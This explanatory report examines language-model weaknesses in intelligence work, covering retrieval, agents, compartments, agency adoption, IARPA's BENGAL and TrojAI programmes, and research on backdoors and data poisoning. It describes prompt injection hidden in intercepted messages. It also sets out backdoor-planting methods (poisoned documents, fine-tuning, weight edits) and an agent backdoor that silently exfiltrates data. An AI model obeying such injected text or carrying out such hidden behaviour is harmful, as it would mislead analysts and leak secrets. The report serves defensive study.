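# Finding and fixing weaknesses in language models used for intelligence and security work

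## What do intelligence agencies use language models for, and where can they be attacked?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to predict the next piece of text. One that predicts well enough can also answer questions, translate, summarise and draft documents. Intelligence agencies collect more material than their staff can read, much of it in foreign languages, and some now use LLMs to process it.

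The models can fail such users in several ways. A saboteur may have altered the model before the agency received it, or a document may contain text written to mislead it. The model may also reveal a secret to a colleague who isn't authorised to see it, or give a false answer without any attack. The review *LLMs for Multi-Modal Knowledge Extraction and Analysis in Intelligence/Safety-Critical Applications* (Israelsen and Sarkar, 2023), written at the defence contractor RTX, counts as a vulnerability anything that makes a model prone to worse performance "through attack, misuse, or normal operation". Normal operation belongs on that list because an analyst who passes on a false claim does the same harm whether or not an enemy planted it.

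### From raw text to an agent

Training starts with a very large collection of text, which software splits into tokens (words or parts of words). The model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A training program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program shifts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process across the whole collection.

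Large models already had hundreds of billions of weights by 2023, as Israelsen and Sarkar noted. Nobody writes facts or rules into the weights by hand or can read them out by inspection. A model that seems to work normally can therefore contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and a customer can fine-tune the model again to teach it the house style or a region's vocabulary. An agency can do this on its own machines with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, but needs the vendor's cooperation to fine-tune a proprietary model.

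An LLM's weights stop changing when training ends, so they contain nothing about newer reports. Retrieval adds this information to the LLM's input. Software splits the agency's documents into passages, and a smaller model converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question too, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and places them in the LLM's input next to the question. The LLM usually answers from these passages, but nothing forces it to.

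This arrangement causes a great deal of trouble because the agency's standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Developers mark the source of each part and train the model to treat the parts differently, but this learned behavior is much weaker than the barrier an operating system puts between two users' files.

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as search, email or code, over several steps. The developer gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting them. When the model outputs a request in that format, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues until it produces a final answer. The model only produces text, and other software acts on it, so much of an agent's safety depends on what that software has permission to do.

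### Clearances, compartments and need-to-know

The US government grades its secrets by the harm that disclosure would do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with material up to a given grade. Before sharing a document with a cleared person, whoever holds it must also judge that the person needs it for their work, a rule called need-to-know. Some classified information is further restricted to compartments, which are open only to named people, whatever their general clearance. A compartment often protects a single human source or method of interception.

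Two analysts with the same Top Secret clearance may have the right to see different documents about the same subject, so an assistant that serves both has to give them different answers to the same question. Ordinary search software does this by checking permissions before it shows a document. Fine-tuning provides no point at which to make that check. If a contractor fine-tunes a model on both analysts' files, what the model learns from one compartment is stored in the same weights as everything else, and every user gets those weights.

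Permissions on single documents also don't prevent aggregation, which means combining harmless facts to work out a sensitive one. Human readers have always been able to do this slowly, but a system that can search thousands of reports to answer one question makes it quick.

### What the agencies are known to use

Most public knowledge of how intelligence agencies use language models comes from speeches and press releases, which tend to describe ambitions more fully than systems. In January 2025 John Ratcliffe, then the nominee for CIA director, told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) that the agency's Directorate of Analysis used LLMs. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports on an April 2026 speech by Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, who said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The agency intends to put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software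 to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against its tradecraft standards and flag trends for a person to review. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement. Ellis's remarks, as Defense One relayed them, do not rule out that a person chose the sources or corrected the draft, which would matter a lot for the risk of errors.

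The CIA is also buying technology faster. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, said that new technology used to take up to 24 months to acquire and at least nine more to assess for security. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, but he did not say how long the security assessment takes today. He also described a "data sprint" to standardise and integrate the agency's data, which would make an assistant far more useful but would also mean that a single mistake in permissions could expose more secrets.

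Some of this pressure comes from the president. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, gave the military and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. It set the same deadline for proposing standard methods of testing them. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is setting up a mission centre for AI as part of a reorganisation that should reach full capacity in January 2027.

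The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the War Department, includes the NSA and several other intelligence agencies, and it publishes more than the CIA does. It grades its cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 5 is the highest for controlled unclassified information, Level 6 handles classified data, and Level 7 covers top secret and other especially sensitive work (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). The department's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, operates at Level 5. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the platform's user count across the whole department as of July, but most of those users are presumably doing office work that has little to do with intelligence. At the end of August, the platform added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT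 join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

Anthropic's Claude was the early model for classified work. It was introduced through a 2024 deal with the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and the cloud underneath it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later declined to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the War Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". In May 2026 the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would deploy AI at Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop could not establish which of them were already authorised to do so. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department was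 preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

Little public information is available about allied services' use of language models. Semafor reports that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI in 2024, but doesn't name a system or a task.

### One assistant, from training data to email

Suppose an agency builds an assistant for analysts who follow a foreign port. Every night it summarises newly collected intercepted messages, captured paperwork and newspaper articles, all in the local language. When an analyst asks a question, it searches a store of older documents. It can also draft an email to colleagues for the analyst to read and send. A commercial developer supplied the model, and a contractor fine-tuned it on the agency's past reports.

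The assistant is a made-up example, but its parts are ordinary. *BENGAL*, a research programme on LLM weaknesses run by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, lists quickly summarising multilingual material among the uses the agencies want. Ellis talked about using models for drafting. By the War Department's count, staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil by May.

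The White House memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. For the port analysts, that means keeping secrets from people who should not have them, getting accurate answers, and having an assistant that works when they need it.

The first place to attack a model is its training data. Much of it came from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into it. Planting text there to change how a model later behaves is called data poisoning. The attacker cannot know which agency, if any, will buy the model, but publishing a web page costs little. Far fewer people have access to the contractor's fine-tuning data, but they know exactly whose assistant they are altering. Poisoning would probably make the model less accurate. For example, its summaries might turn bland whenever a certain shipping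 company appears. Fine-tuning on classified reports also puts secrecy at risk, because it leaves traces of the reports in the model's weights.

The weights then travel as a file from the developer to the contractor to the agency. An insider at any of those places could alter the file, and so could someone who broke in. A cryptographic fingerprint can prove that the file is the one the developer shipped, but not that the developer's own copy was clean. Israelsen and Sarkar note that systems derived from one underlying model may all inherit its flaws. That is relevant now that the White House has told agencies to set up shared exchanges for models and data across separate networks. Theft of the fine-tuned weights would compromise secrecy. Agencies could also lose access to a model if it were withdrawn, and the dispute over Claude shows that this can happen with no hacker involved. The memorandum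 addresses this risk by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

The assistant differs most from one in a bank or a law firm in its document store, because the people the agency is spying on write part of what goes into it. If the port's management suspects interception, it can put a false sailing date in a message, which might also fool a human reader. Or it can add a line telling any AI system processing the message to leave a certain ship out of its summary. Such a line is a prompt injection, text in a model's input that acts as an instruction although its writer has no authority to give one. A human translator would find the line odd and might report it. This injection would make the summary less accurate, but one involving the email tool would threaten secrecy, and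 a flood of junk messages could make the nightly summaries useless.

Users are the next risk to secrecy. A colleague without access to a compartment may ask the assistant about it out of curiosity, or ask a series of innocent questions whose answers together reveal something secret. A spy inside the agency or an outsider with a stolen login would do the same more patiently. Honest users also put accuracy at risk when they trust the assistant too much. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that staff need training against automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to machines.

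The tools make every earlier fault more serious. Builders often give an assistant a single account for searching, and that account may have wider permissions than the analyst who is asking. If the search uses the assistant's permissions instead of hers, she can obtain documents that she could not open herself. The email tool can send accurate text to people who should not see it. Requiring her approval before sending is a safeguard as long as she keeps reading the drafts closely, even when she is busy.

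The last weak point is the output, which can be wrong even if nobody interferes. The model may hallucinate, producing a statement that neither its sources nor the facts support, and the analyst may miss it. If the agency files the finished summary in the document store, later searches will retrieve it as a source, and an invented sailing date will have a reference number like any genuine record. Analytic standards exist partly to catch such errors, though they were designed for human writers.

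The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that covers most of this path. Its March 2025 edition divides attacks on generative models into supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. The poisoned web page and the altered weights are supply chain attacks. The colleague who coaxes the assistant into revealing something is making a direct prompting attack, and the line hidden in the port's message is an indirect prompt injection. NIST also sorts attacks by the attacker's aim. Three of the aims, breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy, match the losses above. The fourth is enabling misuse, which means getting a model to produce what its owner has forbidden.

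NIST's scheme covers only attacks, so an agency that planned with it alone would be unprepared for errors that no attacker caused, such as the hallucinated sailing date. The older review by Israelsen and Sarkar is a better guide to such failures. They sort weaknesses into ten classes, including reliability, and arrange these by the stages of data preparation, training and deployment. The White House memorandum also defines AI incident response broadly enough to include "intentional or unintentional" loss of performance.

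### What an isolated network prevents

Agencies keep their classified networks apart from the internet. Strictly speaking, an air-gapped network has no link to any outside network, but collected material has to get in, so staff carry it across on checked media or send it through hardware that passes data in only one direction.

This separation blocks several kinds of attack. A stranger cannot log in and question the port assistant. A prompt injection that instructs it to post a document to a web address fails, because there is no route out. The vendor cannot switch the model off remotely or quietly replace it. The developer also does not receive the analysts' questions as training data, which removes one way that secrets could reach the wrong people through training, a concern Fortune describes. Separation seems to have held in November 2026, when hackers got into an unclassified system of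 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the disruption did not affect classified systems.

An air gap does not stop threats that the agency brings in itself. A backdoor can arrive inside a model's weights, on approved media with the correct paperwork. Hostile text can arrive in collected material, which the agency cannot refuse because its job is to read what adversaries write. An injected instruction has no path to the internet from there, but it may have one to every mailbox on the classified network, including those of people outside the compartment. An air gap also does not stop insiders, who already have access to the network, or prevent hallucination.

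Isolation also delays repairs and newer models, because they have to cross the gap too. A flaw that the vendor has fixed for its public customers may therefore remain in the agency's copy for some time. The vendor's staff watch for attacks on the public service, but they cannot see what happens on the agency's copy.

### A model that finds weaknesses in other systems

In June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model made news by finding flaws in classified US systems. Anthropic tightly limits access to Mythos because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The flaws a model finds in other systems are different from flaws in the model itself, although the two are easily confused in headlines.

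Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11 that Anthropic's Mythos model had needed only hours to get into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported for the Associated Press a milder account that an anonymous official gave on June 23. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together under Project Glasswing, a company initiative to secure critical software. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*,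 also describes a red-team exercise, in which a system's owner gives testers permission to attack it, rather than a breach from outside.

The two accounts differ in substance. Finding a vulnerability means identifying a flaw, while exploiting it means using that flaw to get into a system despite any other defences, which can take much longer or prove impossible. The official also spoke of "certain vulnerabilities", while Warner spoke of nearly every system. Rudd was well placed to know, but his words became public only through Warner's brief remark. The official left open whether Mythos later exploited any of the flaws. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The safer reading is that Mythos quickly found real flaws in sensitive systems whose owners had invited the test. The claim that it broke into almost all of them has no public support beyond Warner's remark.

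The test did not examine whether Mythos itself has a backdoor or would fall for a prompt injection. It matters to the port assistant because the assistant runs on ordinary software: a server that holds the weights, a program that checks permissions on the document store, and a mail system. An intruder who found a flaw in any of these could change the documents or copy the weights without having to manipulate the language model. Restricting Mythos would not remove that danger. In a letter that Finley quotes, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of the signatories said they regularly use other models, including open-source ones, for security audits.

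## What research have intelligence agencies paid for?

The main American funder of this work is the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and pays outside teams for research with a high risk of failure. Its two most relevant programs are TrojAI and BENGAL. TrojAI, which took proposals in 2019, funds research on detecting backdoors planted in models. BENGAL, announced in 2023, covers a wider set of weaknesses in LLMs, including those that no attacker causes. IARPA set up the two programs in nearly opposite ways, which affects how much anyone can learn from their results.

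### What BENGAL asked for

Before it wrote the call, IARPA publicly requested information on LLM threats, a step ExecutiveGov described as groundwork for a framework to categorise the risks. A draft of the call followed in October 2023. In *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), IARPA asked for technology that would work like "virus scan" software. It repeated the comparison that December in *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023).

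Most of what BENGAL calls for is closer to a set of tools for checking a model's sources, answers and users while it works than to a virus scanner. A virus scanner searches files for something that doesn't belong there, and a backdoor is roughly that kind of thing. Hallucinations don't fit the comparison, because the same process produces a model's true and false sentences. Scanning the weights also wouldn't reveal that a user is piecing together a secret from harmless questions.

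BENGAL has two 12-month phases. Teams first show that an idea can work, and those that succeed may get a second year to build a demonstration. *BENGAL Program Overview* (McKinnon, 2023), a briefing for prospective bidders by the program's first manager, capped funding at $4 million per team. IARPA later chose five teams, so awards could total at most $20 million under that cap. McKinnon described the aim as taking an idea "from disbelief to doubt", after which a larger program or an agency might pick it up.

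IARPA wants working software from the first year. Each team has to deliver it in a container (a package that includes everything a program needs to run) with a user interface and documentation. An independent evaluator then checks whether it installs easily, and the result counts towards whether the team gets its second year.

Teams choose their own tasks, data, metrics and target scores. IARPA asks for metrics that are easy to interpret and repeat, come with confidence bounds and stay comparable over time. Each team must also explain why its target is hard to reach given the current state of the art. Each team tests its own system three times in each phase, and the evaluator either validates each test or repeats it on separate machines.

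No team gets classified data, so anyone working on secrecy has to build an unclassified imitation of a place where some users are allowed to see things that others are not. A team could, for example, take a company's published emails, label some of them secret, and give invented employees different permissions. Other researchers can repeat a test like that, which they couldn't do with real intelligence reports. But invented secrets may be much easier to tell apart from ordinary text than real ones, where the sensitive fact is often a date or a place name that reveals a source, and the agencies will have to check this themselves.

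### A late start and a missing topic

IARPA planned to start the program in the summer of 2024. At a conference that year, its director, Rick Muller, said the agency had picked its teams, as Hansen (2024) reported for the news site MeriTalk. Hansen also wrote that the program had already begun, but IARPA's current description gives 2026 as the start.

The topics changed during the wait. IARPA's fact sheet of December 2023 listed four, and the current program description has three.

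| Topic | What IARPA wanted in 2023 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and diverse perspectives | Detect slants that hide or promote content; use LLMs to show analysts other readings of an event | Gone |
| Hallucinations and inferences | Catch unsupported statements without blocking sound inferences | Kept |
| Safe information flow | Spot aggregation; strip sensitive details from documents; make a model unlearn | Kept |
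| Poisoned or imperfect sources | Judge a source's reliability and intentions; extract what is reliable from it | Kept |

The missing topic was bias, which McKinnon defined to include cognitive, ideological, cultural and temporal slants as well as offensive or discriminatory output. He wanted tools that would find an analyst's blind spots and suggest how a particular group might see an event. For example, if most of the port assistant's documents about a dock strike come from the shipping companies, it may summarise every one accurately and still give the analyst only the employers' view.

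IARPA also rewrote its list of general requirements. Its fact sheet required applications to avoid "unwarranted biases and toxic outputs". The program description drops that phrase, leaving the word "bias" only in the program's name, and adds that applications must protect sensitive information and keep working when their inputs are poisoned or corrupted.

IARPA gives no reason for the change. Perhaps none of the winning teams had proposed to work on bias, though Muller still described bias effects as part of the program after he said the selection was done. A change of policy seems at least as likely. Five teams are now working on a program that is narrower and more focused on security than the one IARPA advertised.

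### The five teams

Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California lead the teams. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, evaluates their work. IARPA lists these institutions but doesn't say which topic each one took, so that information has to come from the researchers.

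Columbia's project, CEDAR, deals with hallucination. Adams (2026) reports in *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* that the University of Illinois is a partner and that the team wants to reduce false statements while preserving inferences that a source implies but does not state.

One piece of Pennsylvania's work is also public. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) credits BENGAL and a DARPA program for support. It presents a detector of AI-written text that can show why it classified a text as it did. This would be useful to an intelligence agency because foreign services can now generate plausible local news stories in bulk, and an analyst can't do much with the label "machine-written" if it comes without reasons.

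Their detector runs a text through Gemma 2, a small open-weight Google model. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another LLM reads texts that activate a feature, writes a short description of it, and then predicts from the description alone how strongly the feature will respond to other documents. The researchers keep a feature only if these predictions correlate with its actual responses above a chosen threshold, 0.7 in their main comparison. The detector classifies the text using a weighted sum of the remaining features, and a reviewer can list the ones that contributed most.

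Dugan and colleagues compared detectors of AI-written text, each set to wrongly flag 5% of human-written texts. On texts like those in the training data, an ordinary neural detector caught 99% of the AI-written ones, and a readable detector built on the general-purpose Gemma model caught 81%. On texts unlike the training data, the ordinary detector caught only 53%, while the Gemma-based one caught 89%. Another readable detector, built on the ordinary one, fell from 97% to 49%, so being readable wasn't enough by itself. A team that reported only the first test would have recommended the wrong detector for an agency whose documents keep changing.

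At that setting, even the better detector would wrongly flag about 500 of every 10,000 genuine articles an agency screened. Knowing that software wrote a text also doesn't establish whether its claims are true.

### Shared tests and tests that teams set themselves

TrojAI is run more like a competition. Its evaluators build sets of models, plant backdoors in some of them, and use a hidden test to check whether each team's detector can tell the clean models from the altered ones. IARPA's *TrojAI* describes a series of challenge rounds with a public leaderboard, after which the evaluators analyse the submissions to learn when detectors succeed and fail.

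A shared test is a good way to compare methods. Every team faces the same models, so a higher score can't come from choosing easier ones. Because the answers are hidden, a team can't adjust its detector to fit them, at least within a round. If every team fails on the same kind of backdoor, that suggests the problem is hard rather than that one team was careless.

The arrangement depends on the organisers knowing the right answers, which they do in TrojAI because they planted the backdoors themselves. This is also its main weakness, because a detector may learn patterns particular to the organisers' backdoors, and a foreign service might plant them differently. Running rounds on image classifiers, language models, cybersecurity tools and game-playing agents reduces this danger but can't remove it.

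BENGAL has no single answer key, and McKinnon's slides explicitly rule out shared tasks. An answer key would be hard to write. If a summary concluded from three delayed sailings that a port was short of pilots, two competent analysts could disagree about whether that was a hallucination. It makes some sense to let one team measure invented facts in summaries while another measures leaks between users, and early research into a poorly understood problem probably benefits from several definitions.

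Because teams choose their own tasks, nobody can rank the results. Suppose one team catches 90% of false statements in news summaries and another catches 75% in long conversations. The second method may well be better. Los Alamos can confirm that both numbers are correct, but an agency still won't know which software to install. Teams also have a reason to choose tasks on which their own methods do well. They must set ambitious targets and compare them with the state of the art, which limits this, but they also write the justification themselves.

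It would therefore make sense to use BENGAL's arrangement first, to find out whether a weakness can be measured and reduced at all, and then TrojAI's, to find out which remedy to trust. If BENGAL's teams agree on what counts as a leak or a hallucination, a later program could use their data to build a common hidden test. The "super seedling" format allows for a follow-on program but doesn't guarantee one.

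### AI Forge and the case for public money

AI Forge, announced in June 2026, is the newest American effort and much broader. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, runs it with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that sets standards for AI and tests it. The program covers interpretability (understanding why a model does what it does), control, and adversarial robustness (continuing to work under deliberate attack).

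*AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for researchers in the program, argues that companies underfund this work because it lacks "immediate commercial payoff". Military and intelligence users need AI they can certify, connect to old systems and trust when lives depend on it, and the guide says commercial developers concentrate on other things. According to a DARPA announcement, some of the research needs both very large computers and close knowledge of the mission, which neither companies nor universities can easily combine.

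This argument is stronger for some weaknesses than for others. Every company that sells a chatbot loses customers when the chatbot invents facts, so companies already pay for work on hallucination. Prompt injection threatens any business that lets an agent read its email. Far fewer customers need to keep compartmented information separate inside one model, or to work mainly from documents that a hostile state wrote. Vendors also have little reason to pay for tests that might show their products failing. Independent measurement looks like the best use of public money here, and both IARPA programs provide some.

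The guide sets five challenges in adversarial robustness:

- Make models resilient to poisoned training data even when nobody can find the poison.
- Defend interactive systems against attackers, including other AI systems, that probe repeatedly and adapt.
- Keep a group of cooperating agents working when an adversary has taken over some of them.
- Secure models that go on learning from new data after deployment.
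- Create benchmarks credible enough to support a decision to certify a system.

In the fourth, DARPA takes the debatable position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks, and asks researchers to solve the resulting security problems. Those problems would be severe for the port assistant. A false message in its document store can mislead it when a search retrieves the message, but staff can delete the message. If the assistant also learned from every intercept, the same message could change its weights and, as with fine-tuning, knowledge from one compartment could reach every user. An agency can avoid these problems by leaving the weights alone and updating the document store, which seems the wiser default until someone solves them.

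Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies discussed the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. Their involvement should keep the research close to real needs, but companies that help choose the research questions may steer public money towards problems they want solved.

The awards are small by the standards of AI companies. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* says that first-cycle projects last 12 months and can receive up to $1.5 million each, which covers labour and overheads but not computing. Granted AI (2026) earlier reported a range of $750,000 to $3 million. Only US universities and military academies can apply, and each may submit one proposal per cycle. The nonprofit Riverside Research handles the applications, and IARPA is among the government sponsors. Projects should release their results under permissive open-source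 licences, which lets every agency and vendor use a new defence but also lets attackers study it.

In late August the platform reported 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. In October the program page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, reported nearly 130 responses to the program's request for information but listed no awards.

Two other programs are less directly related to analysts' tools. DARPA's SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team for military systems such as autonomous vehicles, so its findings may only partly apply to language models. Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million of government money. Its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities.

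### Can two-year programs keep up?

One objection to this spending is that models change faster than government programs. BENGAL will finish in 2028 at the earliest, about five years after IARPA chose its topics. Neither agents nor prompt injection appears in the 2023 call, though both would probably be near the top of a similar call today. If a team spends its first year measuring how one model fails, that model may no longer be in use by the second year.

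IARPA anticipated this objection. McKinnon told bidders that the agency had chosen a short format because LLMs were evolving so quickly. But the program then started well over a year late, a delay longer than a whole phase of research. The objection therefore applies more to the contracting than to the two years of work.

Newer programs try to move faster. AI Forge plans a new call about every six months and will revise its list of challenges as often. In April 2026, IARPA launched five AI programs under a type of agreement meant to speed up awards (Smith, 2026, *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*). None of the five is about weaknesses in language models, but the systems they build will need protecting. COSMIC, for example, would build an AI agent that answers intelligence questions from commercial satellite data and public location information.

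IARPA's BENGAL program also funds only methods that carry over to different LLMs and to different versions of them. Teams must state what access to a model they need and, where relevant, justify not using a "black box" method, one that works only from inputs and outputs. A black-box check on whether a summary matches its sources can be used on next year's model with little change. A method that reads a model's internal activity needs the weights, which vendors of proprietary models may not provide, and someone has to refit it for each new model.

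The rule is good but hard to enforce, because a method can work on five of today's models, all trained in similar ways, and still fail on a sixth. Pennsylvania's ordinary detector seemed nearly perfect until it was tested on unfamiliar text. Generality can also reduce accuracy. The readable detector that did best on unfamiliar text lost accuracy on familiar text. An agency with one approved model on an isolated network might reasonably prefer a method built for that model alone.

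A more convincing test would be to freeze a method and then try it on models released afterwards. Los Alamos could do this at the regular evaluations, since new models will appear between them. The 2023 call lets each team choose its own test protocol and doesn't require this test.

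## How is a backdoor planted in a model, and how do scanners look for it?

If the port assistant had a backdoor in its weights, it might summarise every message correctly for a year, then falsely report a quiet day at the port when a message contained an unusual phrase. Ordinary testing would probably miss this because nobody would think to type that phrase.

A model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats hostile code as familiar malware, which existing scanners can look for. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because it consists only of numbers that look like the rest of the weights.

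### Ways to plant a backdoor

Data poisoning is the most common method in the research. The attacker writes documents in which the trigger comes just before the desired response. Training lowers the loss on these documents as it does on any others, so the model learns that the response follows the trigger.

Getting such documents into a training set can be cheap. Some large datasets are spread over many web domains, and an attacker can buy domains that have expired and choose what later developers download from them. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a well-known set of captioned images, at about $60.

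A supplier can plant a backdoor more directly by fine-tuning the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI's final report, describes someone who downloads a popular open-weight model, fine-tunes it to respond to a trigger, and uploads it again under a similar name. The contractor who fine-tunes the port assistant would have an even better opportunity, because the agency expects the model to come back changed.

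TrojAI's evaluators made all their backdoored LLMs by fine-tuning. In their first LLM round, a fixed phrase produced a fixed reply. They trained later models to answer the question properly and then move into an advertisement for a related fictional product. These models also generated advertisements that weren't in their training examples. A planted response can therefore be a behaviour with no fixed wording, which defeats some scanners.

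An attacker who can write to the model file may not need to train the model to plant a backdoor. Researchers can change a single fact in a model by locating the layer that stores it and calculating a small change to the weights there. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which used this technique to plant backdoors in models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights from only 15 pairs of examples, often with attack success rates near 100%. Other researchers used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the trigger. An attacker could also alter the model's architecture, but a buyer can catch that fairly easily by comparing it with the published design.

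Reese and colleagues know of no hidden triggers in real use so far. Tests of TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because detectors miss well-made backdoors, and a foreign service would probably save one for a more valuable target than a public repository.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

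Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. An attacker would need to plant roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to control 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned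 documents through each training set. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the effect depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

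Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. The fine-tuning result probably matters more for the port assistant, because it means that adding thousands of honest reports to the contractor's data would do little to weaken the effect of a few poisoned ones.

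The study has limits. Gibberish is easy to notice and of little use to a spy, and the researchers leave open whether subtler behaviour takes more documents. Their largest model was small by the standards of leading developers. They also did not put the poisoned models through the full later training that produces an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They showed that a simple backdoor can be planted with few documents, but it might not survive until the model is delivered.

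Follow-up work found that fine-tuning can remove much of the effect of poisoned data, but not always all of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison planted in public discussions to make a model favour one name over another. At the highest dose, a model with 65 million weights went from choosing the favoured name 55% of the time to 74%. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions removed about 60% of this effect, and more than 85% of the effect in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights. This suggests that larger models may lose planted opinions more easily. A backdoor could be more durable, because ordinary fine-tuning data is unlikely to contain the trigger and so would do little to remove the response.

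*SilentCall* (2026) is closer to the port assistant's situation because it deals with agents. The researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a 2026 date and an extra tool call that sent data out. The user saw the same reply either way. The absolute number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor took hold. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent made the extra call even without the trigger, which would make the backdoor much easier to notice.

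Some evidence suggests that model size matters as well as the number of poisoned examples. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites a result in which a larger model needed more poisoned examples to learn a backdoor reliably. It is also less clear whether a poisoned web page could make an agent act. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses that question and notes that the closest earlier studies of pretraining measured only what chatbots wrote.

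### Why TrojAI inspected finished models

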